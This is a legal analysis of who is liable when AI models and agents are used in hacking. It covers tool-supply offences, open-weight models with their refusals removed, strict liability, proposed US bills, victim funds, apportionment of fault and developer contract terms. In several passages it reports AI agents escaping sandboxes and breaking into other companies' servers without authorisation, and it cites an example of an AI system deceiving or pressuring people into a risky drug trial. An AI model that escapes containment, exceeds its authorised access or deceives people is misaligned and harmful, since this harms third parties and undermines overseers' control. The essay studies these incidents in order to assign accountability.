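Some countries punish people for supplying hacking tools even if nobody has used them. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, requires countries to criminalise making or distributing a program designed or adapted primarily for computer crime, if the supplier intends someone to use it that way. The article excludes tools for authorised testing and for protecting computers.

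The United States joined the convention but reserved the right not to apply this rule to tools for damaging data or disrupting systems. American prosecutors therefore rely more on aiding-and-abetting charges, as in Huddleston's case, and on narrower statutes, such as the interception-device law they used against Hutchins.

Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act is wider. It covers anyone who makes, adapts or supplies an article intending it to be used for hacking, and anyone who supplies one believing it is likely to be used that way, even if they don't want it to be. An article can be any program or electronic data, so a model's parameters would qualify. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. To avoid criminalising the security industry, official guidance tells prosecutors to consider what the tool does, how widely it is used for lawful purposes, and whether the supplier gave it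 to vetted professionals or posted it openly.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court read the German tool offence more narrowly in 2009. It held that the offence covers a program only if its developer made it for use in crime. Being suitable for crime, or even especially suitable, is not enough.

In Japan, it is a crime to create, without a good reason, a virus meant for other people's computers. In 2024 a Tokyo court convicted a man with little technical background who had used chatbots to help him write one, although he had not attacked anyone. He received a suspended three-year sentence.

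### Publishing a model without its safeguards

In the stripped-model case the extortionist is guilty of extortion, whichever tool he used. In Britain he may also have committed an offence by removing the model's refusals, before he contacted any victim. Section 3A covers only tools for computer misuse, so it would apply if he meant the model to break into computers but not if he only wanted help with threatening letters.

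The developer released the model for lawful work and did not want extortionists to succeed, so it lacks the intention that made Huddleston guilty. It faces more risk under British law. A developer that releases a capable model to the whole world must believe that someone will use it for hacking, and section 3A, read literally, could make the release a crime. The prosecutors' guidance weighs against that result where a model has many lawful users, but it protects developers less than an exemption in the statute would.

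Suppose someone else removes the refusals and publishes the result. She is in Huddleston's position if she advertises it on a hackers' forum and helps buyers point it at company networks, even if she never attacks anyone. She is in Moore's position if she publishes it with a research paper so that others can test their defences. Many people would fall between the two, because they upload an "uncensored" model to a public site with a note that it refuses less, and their users include novelists and security testers as well as criminals. An American prosecutor would have to prove that the uploader meant to help somebody commit a crime, and indifference would not be enough. A British prosecutor could succeed by proving that she believed a hacker was likely to use it, which would be hard to deny if users had told her about their break-ins.

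A model with its refusals removed is still a general-purpose model that can write poems and correct spreadsheets, so it is hard to call it a program adapted primarily for crime. That description fits much better if the publisher has also trained the model on working attacks.

FBI Director Kash Patel drew a related distinction when he testified to Congress in September 2026. Tucker of the Associated Press reports that Patel wanted to concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes, and did not want to punish someone who lawfully created a model that a criminal then changed and spread. His testimony would reassure the developer in the stripped-model case, but it concerned the bureau's priorities and does not bind a future director.

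### When nobody intended the break-in

Innocent agency applies only if there is a guilty person behind the agent. No such person has emerged in the Hugging Face break-in, or in the other intrusions that AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026. Tucker asked several former Justice Department officials whether prosecutors could bring charges. Kiran Raj, who specialises in cybersecurity law, saw no sign that the companies had directed their agents to enter anyone's network. He thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's apparent intention to its company. Michael Zweiback was more open to a case against a company that tested its agents recklessly, and said the department would have to decide whether to make an example of such a company.

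Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, says that Leonard Bailey, who once led a cybersecurity unit at the US Justice Department, would not bring a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as it stands. The department's policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised.

The law professor Paul Ohm told the Senate hearing that the reports on the break-in would read like an indictment with a confession included if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Under federal law, a company is generally guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of his job and at least partly for the company's benefit, because the employee's intention counts as the company's. The law recognises no intention in an AI agent, so when a company gives an employee's work to an agent, prosecutors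 no longer have an employee's intention to attribute to the company.

Cohen and colleagues try to fill the gap with the reckless-damage offence. They suggest a company could be guilty if it switched off a capable model's safeguards, told it to exploit software flaws and left it with some connection to the outside world. This may well be reckless, but the offence also requires intentional access to the victim's computer, and a company that built a sandbox to keep its agents in did not intend them to get into Hugging Face.

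Elimu Kajunju, another lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company to suffer such an escape can say it did not know what its models could do. He has a point, since Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed similar incidents after OpenAI. But a company that knows an agent might escape knows only of a risk, and taking that risk is at most reckless. To prove knowledge, a prosecutor would need to show something close to certainty, for example that a manager could see agents entering another company's systems and let them continue. Courts can also treat a person as knowing a fact if he believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. That argument is harder to make against OpenAI because its staff investigated the suspicious activity they saw in June, although they judged it badly.

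The law professor Gabriel Weil fears that an agent might do something for which a person would go to prison, and that current law might hold nobody liable (Bloomberg, cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This is largely right about hacking crimes that no human intended. It would be too pessimistic if applied to civil law, because a negligence claim doesn't depend on intention.

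The user in the loose-instruction case benefits from the same gap, because he wanted only a booking. He would lose that protection if he watched the agent break in once and sent it back for another booking. A computer's owner can also remove any doubt by telling the person behind an agent to keep out. An article on Mondaq describes *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a company broke the law by continuing to use Facebook after getting a letter telling it to stop, even though Facebook's users had shared their passwords with it. In March 2026 a federal judge barred the AI company Perplexity from using its browser agent to shop on Amazon for customers, as Wu recounts in a commentary for a Harvard law journal. In such disputes the company intends its agent to visit the site, so the argument is almost entirely about permission rather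 than intent.

Federal officials have promised to be tough but haven't said how they would prove intent. In June 2026 President Trump told the attorney general, in Executive Order 14409, to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. An executive order can't change what prosecutors have to prove. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violated criminal law, according to Tucker. Mills (2026) reported in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that nobody had brought criminal charges over OpenAI's incidents by mid-October, although California's attorney general had opened an inquiry.

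### Suing under the hacking statute

Section 1030(g) of the Act would let the clinic sue the jailbreaker but not the developer, because it bars suits over the negligent design of hardware, software or firmware. Congress added that bar in 2001. Anyone suing under the section has to show a violation of the Act, so a civil claim faces the same problem of intent as a prosecution, although the standard of proof is lower.

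Cohen and colleagues present section 1030(g) as a possible route to damages based on recklessness or foreseeability, but they don't discuss that bar. A claim that a company recklessly ran a dangerous test might avoid the bar, because running software is different from designing it, but the claimant would still have to prove intentional access. Cohen and colleagues cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a judge found that a car owner had adequately alleged intent after a remote software update caused damage that Porsche had not intended. Porsche did intend to send the update to the car, so the case is closer to Morris's than to Hugging Face's.

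The bar applies only to claims under the Act, so plaintiffs can still sue under state law for negligence or a defective product. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm has suggested Congress amend the Act to let consumers sue developers and deployers when an AI agent carries out a cyberattack.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to create criminal and civil liability for operators and developers of AI agents. Under their AI Agent Accountability Act, as Mills summarises it, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable if it knew or had reason to know what its system could do and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The U.S. attorney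 general and state attorneys general could prosecute both groups, 葉 reports.

Liability depends heavily on whether the agent or its user has to be reckless. If it is the agent, a court would have to decide whether software consciously disregarded a risk, the kind of question existing law avoids by treating software as a tool. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan as making users liable for reckless deployment, which would be much easier to apply. A jury would ask what the user in the loose-instruction case knew about his agent when he stopped watching it. If he had no idea it might hack anything, he would be innocent. OpenAI knew far more about its agents, and it could be both operator and developer.

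The bill's test for developers, whether they had reason to know, is a negligence standard, and Murphy's office told them in the headline of its announcement to prioritise safety "or Face Prison Time", according to Targeted News Service. American law does sometimes imprison people for negligence. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), an appeals court upheld a six-month prison term for a railway supervisor whose project had left an oil pipeline unprotected. A worker's digger broke the pipeline open, and oil ran into a river. But everybody on that site could have understood that a pipeline needed covering. Every leading AI developer already knows that its models can hack, so its guilt would depend almost entirely on whether its safeguards were reasonable. There is no settled standard for that yet, which makes it hard for the law to give developers fair notice of what it forbids, as a criminal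 law must. Congress could reduce this problem by listing required safeguards or by limiting prison to executives who knew that theirs were inadequate.

In the jailbreak case, the developer could defend itself by showing that its safeguards were reasonable even though one user got past them. The developer in the stripped-model case would face more legal risk, because a court might hold that refusals anyone can delete are not a reasonable safeguard. On that reading, releasing the parameters of any model that is good at hacking could be a crime. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, and a bill that might ban them indirectly should at least make clear whether such a release is a crime.

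Prosecutions could also make companies more secretive. Cohen and colleagues note that Anthropic found its own agents' intrusions only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and that two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing. A company that expected charges might search less thoroughly or keep what it found to itself. A duty to report incidents would help, particularly if prompt reporting reduced the penalty.

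Other objections are more general. Bailey told Johnson that laws like the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act are supposed to be neutral between technologies, and he was unsure whether amending that act to cover AI hacks would help. At the September hearing, the Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China. Competition with China is a reason to keep the bill narrow, but a weak argument for letting a company break into other American businesses without penalty. Krook would go further than the senators in one respect, by holding users liable without proof of intent for risks that are common knowledge.

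The senators announced the bill on 1 October 2026. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, described it that day as already introduced, but LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it. The bill remains a proposal, and even if Congress passes it, prosecutors could not use it for the Hugging Face break-in because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. The Philippine law of June 2000 likewise came too late to be used against de Guzman.

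## Making developers pay without proof of fault

If the payroll company and the developer were both careful and the thief got the records anyway, the victims would have no negligence claim against either, and a product liability claim would require a defect. For a few dangerous activities, the law makes whoever carries on the activity pay for the harm it causes, even without carelessness or a defect. Some scholars and legislators want to treat AI development the same way.

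### Blasting, tigers and reservoirs

The rule goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst through old shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords made him pay because he had collected something on his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped. American courts apply a similar rule to blasting with explosives, and a separate rule makes owners of wild animals pay for the harm the animals do. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to dynamite and to a neighbour's pet tiger.

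Dogs might be a closer comparison for most AI agents. Under the traditional common-law rule, a dog's owner pays without proof of carelessness only if he knew or had reason to know that the dog was unusually dangerous. By analogy, a developer would pay without such proof for harm done by a model it knew was much easier to hijack than others.

The second Restatement of Torts lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

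- how likely it is to harm people or property
- how serious the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place where the defendant carries it on
- whether its value to the community outweighs its dangers

The third Restatement reduces these to two requirements. The activity must create a highly significant and foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

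Courts apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities sparingly. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the chemical's manufacturer strictly liable for shipping it, because the leak seemed to result from somebody's carelessness, which negligence law could deal with.

### Whether a capable agent qualifies

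Reasonable care can't eliminate the risk of prompt injection. But the payroll theft caused no physical harm, so it would fall outside the rule even if a court called AI development abnormally dangerous. Strict liability also covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity so dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mother mink on a nearby farm into killing their kittens. The farmer lost his strict liability claim because the risk of frightening mink isn't what makes blasting so dangerous. Similarly, if a developer were strictly liable because its model could black out a city, that liability wouldn't cover leaked wage records.

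A model that can attack power stations by itself is a better candidate for liability without proof of fault. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that courts could treat training and deploying the most advanced systems as abnormally dangerous, though he accepts that this would significantly extend existing law.

Common usage is the main obstacle. Only a few companies train frontier models, which helps Weil's argument. But the third Restatement's commentary treats electricity transmission as common even where a single company does it, because the wires reach most buildings and most people benefit. AI agents may soon be just as widespread. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines are already adopting them. Ramakrishnan adds that it will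 become harder to call dangerous models uncommon as more developers learn to build them. This makes the test awkward, because the same spread would increase the danger to the public.

### When a criminal sets off the harm

Strict liability can apply even when a criminal causes the harm. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves broke into an explosives storage site in Alaska and blew it up to hide what they had taken, damaging buildings as far as two miles away. The state's Supreme Court ruled that the companies responsible for the explosives were strictly liable, reasoning that it was not extraordinary for thieves to destroy the evidence.

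Other authorities are more lenient. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), somebody deliberately blocked a basin and left the tap running, and the Privy Council held that the landlord did not have to pay for the flooding below. The second Restatement keeps strict liability when a third party's innocent, negligent or reckless act triggers the harm, but it does not mention deliberate crimes.

Courts have also generally refused to extend the rule from people who use dangerous things to people who sell them. Ramakrishnan cites *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), in which Oregon's Supreme Court required the danger to be inherent in the activity. Ramakrishnan also cites the third Restatement's comment that the danger of guns lies in their improper use, not their sale.

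The developer in the jailbreak case resembles the companies that stored explosives, because it was running the model on its own computers when the user misused it. The developer in the stripped-model case resembles a gun seller, because the extortionist was running his own copy. Common-law strict liability could therefore be harsher on a developer that kept control of its model than on one that gave control away. A legislature could avoid that result by expressly covering open-weight releases.

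### Why a careful developer might still pay

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't prove negligence or a defect when a few companies keep the evidence inside their laboratories. Solving this problem doesn't require strict liability, since the malfunction doctrine would also ease the burden of proof. The institute's other main argument is that frontier AI, like blasting, remains very risky even with safeguards. This is a stronger reason for strict liability, because making carelessness easier to prove wouldn't help someone injured by a careful company.

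Developers can also spread losses that would ruin an individual. Suppose a developer has 1,000 customers like the careful payroll company, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million theft. The developer should expect about ten thefts a year, costing $100 million in total, and could cover them by charging each customer $100,000 more a year. The people whose records the thieves take can't spread their losses this way, and most of them don't know which model their employer's payroll company uses.

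Criminal misuse strengthens the case for strict liability because the criminal often can't pay. LawAI, a legal research institute, told a group of senators that existing law does too little to deter malicious use of AI. It recommended strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for malicious use of stolen models and open weights.

### Weil's damages for near misses

Strict liability can't fully deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or leave nobody alive to sue. Weil would therefore add punitive damages to smaller cases that reveal the same danger. In one of his examples, an AI system deceives or pressures people into joining a risky drug trial, and some of them fall ill. The victims can sue over their illness, but the incident is also evidence that the system might do something far worse.

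Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year. The developer could pay at most $50 billion before it ran out of money, so its expected cost is only $5 million a year. Now suppose the same weakness causes five near misses a year, each doing $1 million of damage. A court could make up the missing $95 million by adding $19 million in punitive damages to the award for each near miss. With ordinary compensation included, the developer would then expect to pay $105 million a year, which equals the model's total expected harm.

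The result depends heavily on a probability nobody can measure well. If the true chance of catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, the award for each near miss should be $190 million. A jury would have to choose between such figures after hearing experts disagree.

American law creates further problems. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, so courts or a legislature would have to relax that rule. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court held that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in this example is 19 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from punishing a defendant for injuring people outside the case. Weil's supporters could reply that his damages reflect a risk the defendant took. They could also cite *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which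 the Court upheld an award more than 500 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. That reply is arguable at best after the 2003 and 2007 decisions.

Compulsory insurance would avoid some of these difficulties. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes Weil's plan to require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities and reserve punitive damages for uninsurable risks. Weil also proposes putting part of those damages into an AI safety fund and having legislatures announce the rules before the first case, so that developers can respond in time.

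Ramakrishnan counts Weil among the few supporters of strict liability who have considered misuse, and cites him for a version limited to abnormally dangerous capabilities. Under that version, the payroll developer would not be strictly liable, because reading and sending email is an ordinary ability. The developer in the stripped-model case would be liable if the extortionist had used the model to attack well-defended networks without help, but not if the model had only written his threats. Punitive damages would depend on what the incident revealed about the risk of catastrophe. A payroll theft that succeeded only because of the company's loose permissions would reveal little. The Hugging Face break-in is a more plausible near miss, since agents that can escape a sandbox and enter another company's servers might do much greater damage elsewhere.

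### The institute's bill and the CLAIM Act

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures, separate from the institute's product liability bill. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so courts would not need to weigh the six factors. It covers developers whose models could cause a catastrophe and that have used more than 10²⁶ basic calculations in a training run, though each state could change that figure.

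The harm must also be catastrophic. The bill requires at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage within a year. The payroll victims' $10 million loss is one-hundredth of the property damage threshold, and copying records probably isn't property damage. A break-in at one clinic is unlikely to qualify as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

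For large enough harms, the bill has no exception for attackers or jailbreaks. If a criminal hijacked an agent and used it to shut down a state's power grid, the developer would be liable however careful it had been, provided its model caused the harm. But the bill excludes contributors so remote that no reasonable jury could call them a proximate cause, and the developer's lawyers would use those words to argue that the criminal's act was a superseding cause. A state that wanted to prevent this argument should add a sentence about crimes by third parties.

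The bill makes a developer that publishes a model's parameters liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release, including those caused by altered copies. People remove models' refusals so often that a developer could hardly call it unforeseeable. Because the bill covers only frontier developers, a criminal who removed the refusals would owe nothing under it, and neither would deployers or ordinary users, though all of them would remain liable under other law. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost on to deployers or users.

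The general provision covers "all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier AI model" and doesn't include the limits for open-weight models. If a court applied only the open-weight provision to open-weight models, their developers would no longer be liable after five years, while hosts would remain liable indefinitely. A court might instead apply both provisions, in which case the five-year limit would have almost no effect.

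Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (CLAIM Act) on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm their agents cause. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, which is stricter than the Hawley–Murphy bill's requirement of reasonable safeguards.

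A rule of this kind would clearly help in the loose-instruction case, where the agent broke into the booking system with no attacker involved. In the payroll and stripped-model cases, the developer would argue that a criminal caused the harm and only used the agent as a tool. Congress would need to decide whether an agent still counts as the developer's after a stranger has hijacked it or a user has removed its refusals. If so, developers would have to pay for the harm from much of the world's computer crime.

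Other federal proposals would protect developers in these cases. The Fulcrum summarises a framework under which developers would not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. Yet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that making creators liable was the best way to guarantee safety. The two positions are compatible only if creators are not liable for hijackings and jailbreaks.

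### Benefits the developer does not collect

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes developers bear all the costs of misuse when they collect only part of the benefits of good use. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $100 million and bring other people $400 million in benefits they don't pay for. Criminals would use it to do $200 million of harm that no reasonable safeguard could prevent. The release would leave society $300 million better off, but a strictly liable developer would cancel it to avoid losing $100 million. Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing for the harm, so it would release the model.

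The rule could also change what a developer does after it decides to release a model. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that gets a copy of a model's parameters and carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases. If the developer had to pay for the university's mistakes, it might stop supplying universities. He thinks liability has probably already driven some valuable vaccines off the market.

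In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), a case about damage from a traction engine, the judge reasoned that if a dangerous machine doesn't earn enough to pay for the damage it does, the public is better off without it. This argument is persuasive when the owner collects most of the machine's benefits, but much less so for a free model that thousands of hospitals and small businesses use.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) proposes keeping strict liability and subsidising the kinds of AI development that benefit others. The legal economist Steven Shavell has defended the same combination for risky activities in general. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change how a developer handles a borderline request. If a user asks for code that is probably for honest work but could be used in an attack, answering adds to the developer's expected liability, while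 refusing doesn't reduce its subsidy. Only a subsidy for particular answers would fix this, and he doubts that any legislature could design one.

He also doesn't think that limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities solves the problem. A model that can attack infrastructure on its own differs only by degree from one that finds flaws in complex code, an ability that is valuable to defenders. The institute's bill partly avoids this problem because courts can count deaths and dollars more easily than they can classify abilities. But under the bill, developers would pay after a catastrophe even if releasing the model had prevented several others.

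A negligence rule can leave strangers uncompensated for harm. In the example above, the people who suffer $200 million of harm may get none of the $400 million in benefits, and nobody asked whether they would accept the harm. Ramakrishnan accepts that the law will sometimes have to refuse injured people compensation to protect benefits to others. Refusing compensation is easier to accept when small losses are spread over many people than when a patient dies because a jailbroken model disabled a hospital.

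### Shields for audited developers

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, considers two alternatives to ordinary liability for harms short of catastrophe. One would protect developers from lawsuits in return for opening their work to scrutiny.

California's SB 813, in its May 2025 version, would let private organisations approved by the state's attorney general audit and certify developers. A certified developer would have a defence against tort claims for personal injury or property damage. A patient hurt after the clinic's systems failed could therefore lose a claim, while the 40,000 payroll victims would keep theirs because they lost only money. The narrower federal RISE Act would protect developers from liability for errors their products make when used by licensed professionals, such as doctors or engineers.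 To qualify, developers would have to publish detailed information about the products and avoid recklessness and fraud. The professional would be responsible for the result.

Haykel warns that auditors who depend on developers for business might compete by being lenient, and that an attorney general may lack the expertise to notice. An audit can also go out of date within weeks, which is particularly worrying for prompt injection because attackers adapt to the defences the auditor tested. The schemes are voluntary, so the least careful developers could stay out of them.

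A more limited shield would protect a certified developer only against claims by its own customers. The payroll company, which chose the model and could negotiate its price, would lose its claim against the developer, but the 40,000 people would keep theirs. This is fairer than full immunity, though their claims might still fail under the rule on purely financial loss. Another option is to cap damages, which gives developers certainty but leaves victims to bear any loss above the cap, which could be very large.

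### Funds that pay victims directly

Haykel's second alternative is a no-fault fund, which pays anyone who can show a covered loss. The federal vaccine injury programme, which industry finances, has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s. A similar fund for AI agents could pay each payroll victim $250 without identifying the attacker or deciding whether the developer was careless. It would suit losses too small to justify a lawsuit.

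Setting the contributions would be difficult because there is little data on how often agents cause harm or how much that harm costs. If joining were voluntary, the safest developers might leave to avoid subsidising the others. Developers might also spend less on safety once the fund was paying for their failures. Haykel suggests a federal system for reporting incidents and trial funds for narrow categories of harm, such as unauthorised payments above a minimum amount made by financial agents. Even a narrow fund would need investigators, because some people would stage attacks on their own agents to collect the money.

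The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund preserves the incentive to be careful by compensating victims when the responsible party can't or won't pay, then trying to recover the money from that party. In the payroll case, a similar fund could pay the 40,000 people promptly and then sue the payroll company over the missing approval step. The law would have to let the fund recover purely financial losses that the victims themselves might not be able to claim. If the company had installed the step and the theft had happened anyway, the fund would bear the loss, and the industry would share it through its contributions.

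## Dividing the loss when several parties are liable

No such fund covers AI agents yet. If a court finds both the payroll company and the developer careless, it has to decide how much each pays and who covers the share of an attacker nobody can find.

Most American states use comparative fault, under which a jury gives everyone who contributed to a loss a percentage of the responsibility. In the payroll case, for example, a jury might assign 60% to the attacker, 25% to the payroll company and 15% to the developer.

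Under several liability, each party pays only its own share. The company pays $2.5 million and the developer $1.5 million. The victims recover $4 million of their $10 million loss, or $100 each instead of $250, because nobody pays the attacker's share.

Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the whole $10 million from either business. A business that pays more than its share can recover the excess from the other through a claim for contribution. If the two businesses divide the attacker's $6 million share in proportion to their own shares, the company ends up paying $6.25 million and the developer $3.75 million.

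The developer does much worse if the company is nearly insolvent. Suppose the company has only $2 million. The victims take that and collect the other $8 million from the developer, although the jury found it only 15% responsible. The developer can still claim $4.25 million from the company in contribution, but the company has nothing left. Under several liability, the developer would pay $1.5 million as before, and the victims would get $3.5 million.

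Bublick (2003), in *The End Game of Tort Reform*, quotes a Pennsylvania lawyer who defended joint liability with a story about five boys who throw rocks and break a neighbour's window with one of them. The lawyer said his mother would make him pay for the whole window and leave him to collect from the other four. The neighbour did nothing wrong, so the risk that one boy has no money should fall on another boy. This argument is harder to accept when one defendant was only slightly careless and the bill is $8 million, but otherwise that loss stays with people who weren't careless at all.

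US states have adopted different compromises. In Texas, a defendant generally pays the other parties' shares only if it is more than 50% responsible, so neither business would pay the attacker's share. California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses, which would help the payroll victims, but not for pain and suffering. Under Europe's GDPR, each organisation responsible for the damage is liable for all of it, and whichever one pays can claim back the others' shares.

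The victim can also bear part of the loss. If the clinic in the jailbreak case had poor security, a careless developer could ask the jury to reduce the clinic's damages. The jailbreaker usually could not, because courts have traditionally refused to let someone who meant to cause harm use the victim's carelessness as a defense.

### Comparing carelessness with crime

The 60% in the example depends on the jury being allowed to weigh a crime against carelessness, and courts disagree about whether it may. *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013) shows how little a victim's estate can recover when it may. A former maintenance man robbed and murdered a guest at an Indianapolis motel. He had worked there for two days, and the owner had let him leave with a working master key card. The motel had had four armed robberies in under four years. The jury valued the loss at $2.07 million and assigned 97% of the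 fault to the murderer, 2% to the owner and 1% to the guest, so the guest's estate would have received $41,400. With the same split between the attacker, the company and the developer, each payroll victim would get $7.50.

The trial judge found those percentages contrary to the weight of the evidence and ordered a new trial on them, and Indiana's Supreme Court agreed. But the court refused to hold the owner liable for the murderer's share, because the state's statute requires juries to count intentional acts and has ended joint liability in such cases. The court also noted that a jury may assign a careless landowner a larger share than the criminal, as an earlier Indiana jury had done. If both results are possible, companies and their victims can predict little from the rule.

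Bublick argues that these comparisons can effectively cancel the duty a court has just recognised. Brandon Teena reported two men to a Nebraska sheriff for rape. The sheriff made no effort to arrest them, and they murdered Brandon within the week. The state's Supreme Court held that the county had owed Brandon protection. The trial court then assigned the murderers 85% of the $80,000 in non-economic damages, which left the county owing about $17,000. The Supreme Court reversed that allocation because Nebraska's law did not allow it.

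Those who favour comparison say that a slightly careless party should not pay for a deliberate crime, and that jurors routinely weigh things that have no common measure. Using one method for the careless defendants in a lawsuit and another for the criminal is also cumbersome. Bublick replies that the careless party did cause the whole injury. She uses an example from the third Restatement of Torts, in which a defective airbag fails to inflate and the driver is badly hurt. If the driver hit a tree on an icy road, the manufacturer may owe her full damages. If someone rammed her car on purpose, the manufacturer can shift part of the damages to that person, although the defect and the injury are the same.

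Under the compromise in section 14 of the Restatement's volume on apportionment, published in 2000, a party liable for failing to protect someone from "the specific risk of an intentional tort" must pay the criminal's share as well as its own. The rule applies to a motel owner who leaves master keys with former staff, but not to the airbag manufacturer, because airbags protect against crashes in general.

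The payroll company would then be liable for 85% of the loss, or $8.5 million, and the developer for the remaining $1.5 million. If the developer's fault was also a failure to guard against hijacking, the victims could collect the attacker's share from either business. They could then collect up to $7.5 million in all from the developer, which would cover most of what they would otherwise lose if the company were insolvent. For example, if the company had only $2 million, they would recover $9.5 million. The other $500,000 would be the part of the company's own share that it couldn't pay.

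Deciding which failures count is difficult. A developer that neglected to train its model against hidden instructions failed to guard against a specific kind of attack. A developer that shipped the model without an approval step for bulk email could argue, like the airbag manufacturer, that the step guards just as much against a clerk's typing error. The payroll company could make the same argument, but it would be weaker because the developer had specifically warned the company about hidden instructions.

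Section 14 may not govern the payroll case. The Restatement cautions that special policy considerations may make its system of percentages inappropriate for purely financial losses and invasions of privacy. The Uniform Apportionment of Tort Responsibility Act, a model statute from 2002, has a rule like section 14, but the Act's rule covers only personal injury and property damage.

States could more simply leave unknown attackers out of the verdict, as Bublick suggests. If the jury kept the same ratio between the two businesses, the company's share would be 62.5% and the developer's 37.5%, the same as if the attacker's share were divided between them.

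Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) object that the Restatement reduces responsibility to a question of how to divide the damages. This is most dangerous for the developer, because a juror who doubts that it did anything wrong may compromise by assigning it 5% of the responsibility. Under joint and several liability, the developer could then have to pay almost all the damages. A court should therefore make the jury decide whether the developer is liable before anyone discusses percentages.

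### How contracts move the loss

The payroll company will usually have accepted the developer's standard terms, which can undo the jury's division of the loss between the two businesses. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic supplies its models "as is", and the customer is responsible for judging "where human review is appropriate". The terms limit each side's liability, even for negligence, to the "Fees paid by Customer" over the previous 12 months.

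Suppose the payroll company had paid its developer $200,000 in fees under terms like these, and the victims collected the whole $10 million from the company. Without those terms, the company could recover $3.75 million from the developer in contribution. If a court applied the cap to that claim, the company would recover at most $200,000.

The terms also contain an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's liability. The customer must defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to the customer's "Inputs or other data" and pay any resulting judgment. Inputs are whatever the customer or its users submit to the model, so the attacker's email arguably becomes the payroll company's input when the assistant passes it on. The cap does not apply to indemnities, so if the victims collected $3.75 million from the developer, the developer could try to recover all of it from the payroll company.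 If it succeeded, the company would bear the entire loss.

The company can contest the indemnity, which doesn't apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of the agreement or "violations of law". Lawyers could argue about whether negligence is a violation of law. California law governs the agreement for customers outside Europe, and California courts are reluctant to read a general indemnity as covering the protected party's own active negligence. The indemnity is also worth very little if the customer is insolvent.

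OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 has a similar cap, but lifts it for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. The version that replaced it in January 2026 keeps those exceptions. The 2025 agreement makes the customer indemnify OpenAI against claims related to "Customer Applications", a phrase that plainly covers a payroll assistant. For agents, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state "You are responsible for actions they take" and require users to provide suitable oversight. Both developers promise to protect business customers against claims that their services infringe intellectual property, but their standard terms leave most of the cost of a hijacking with the customer.

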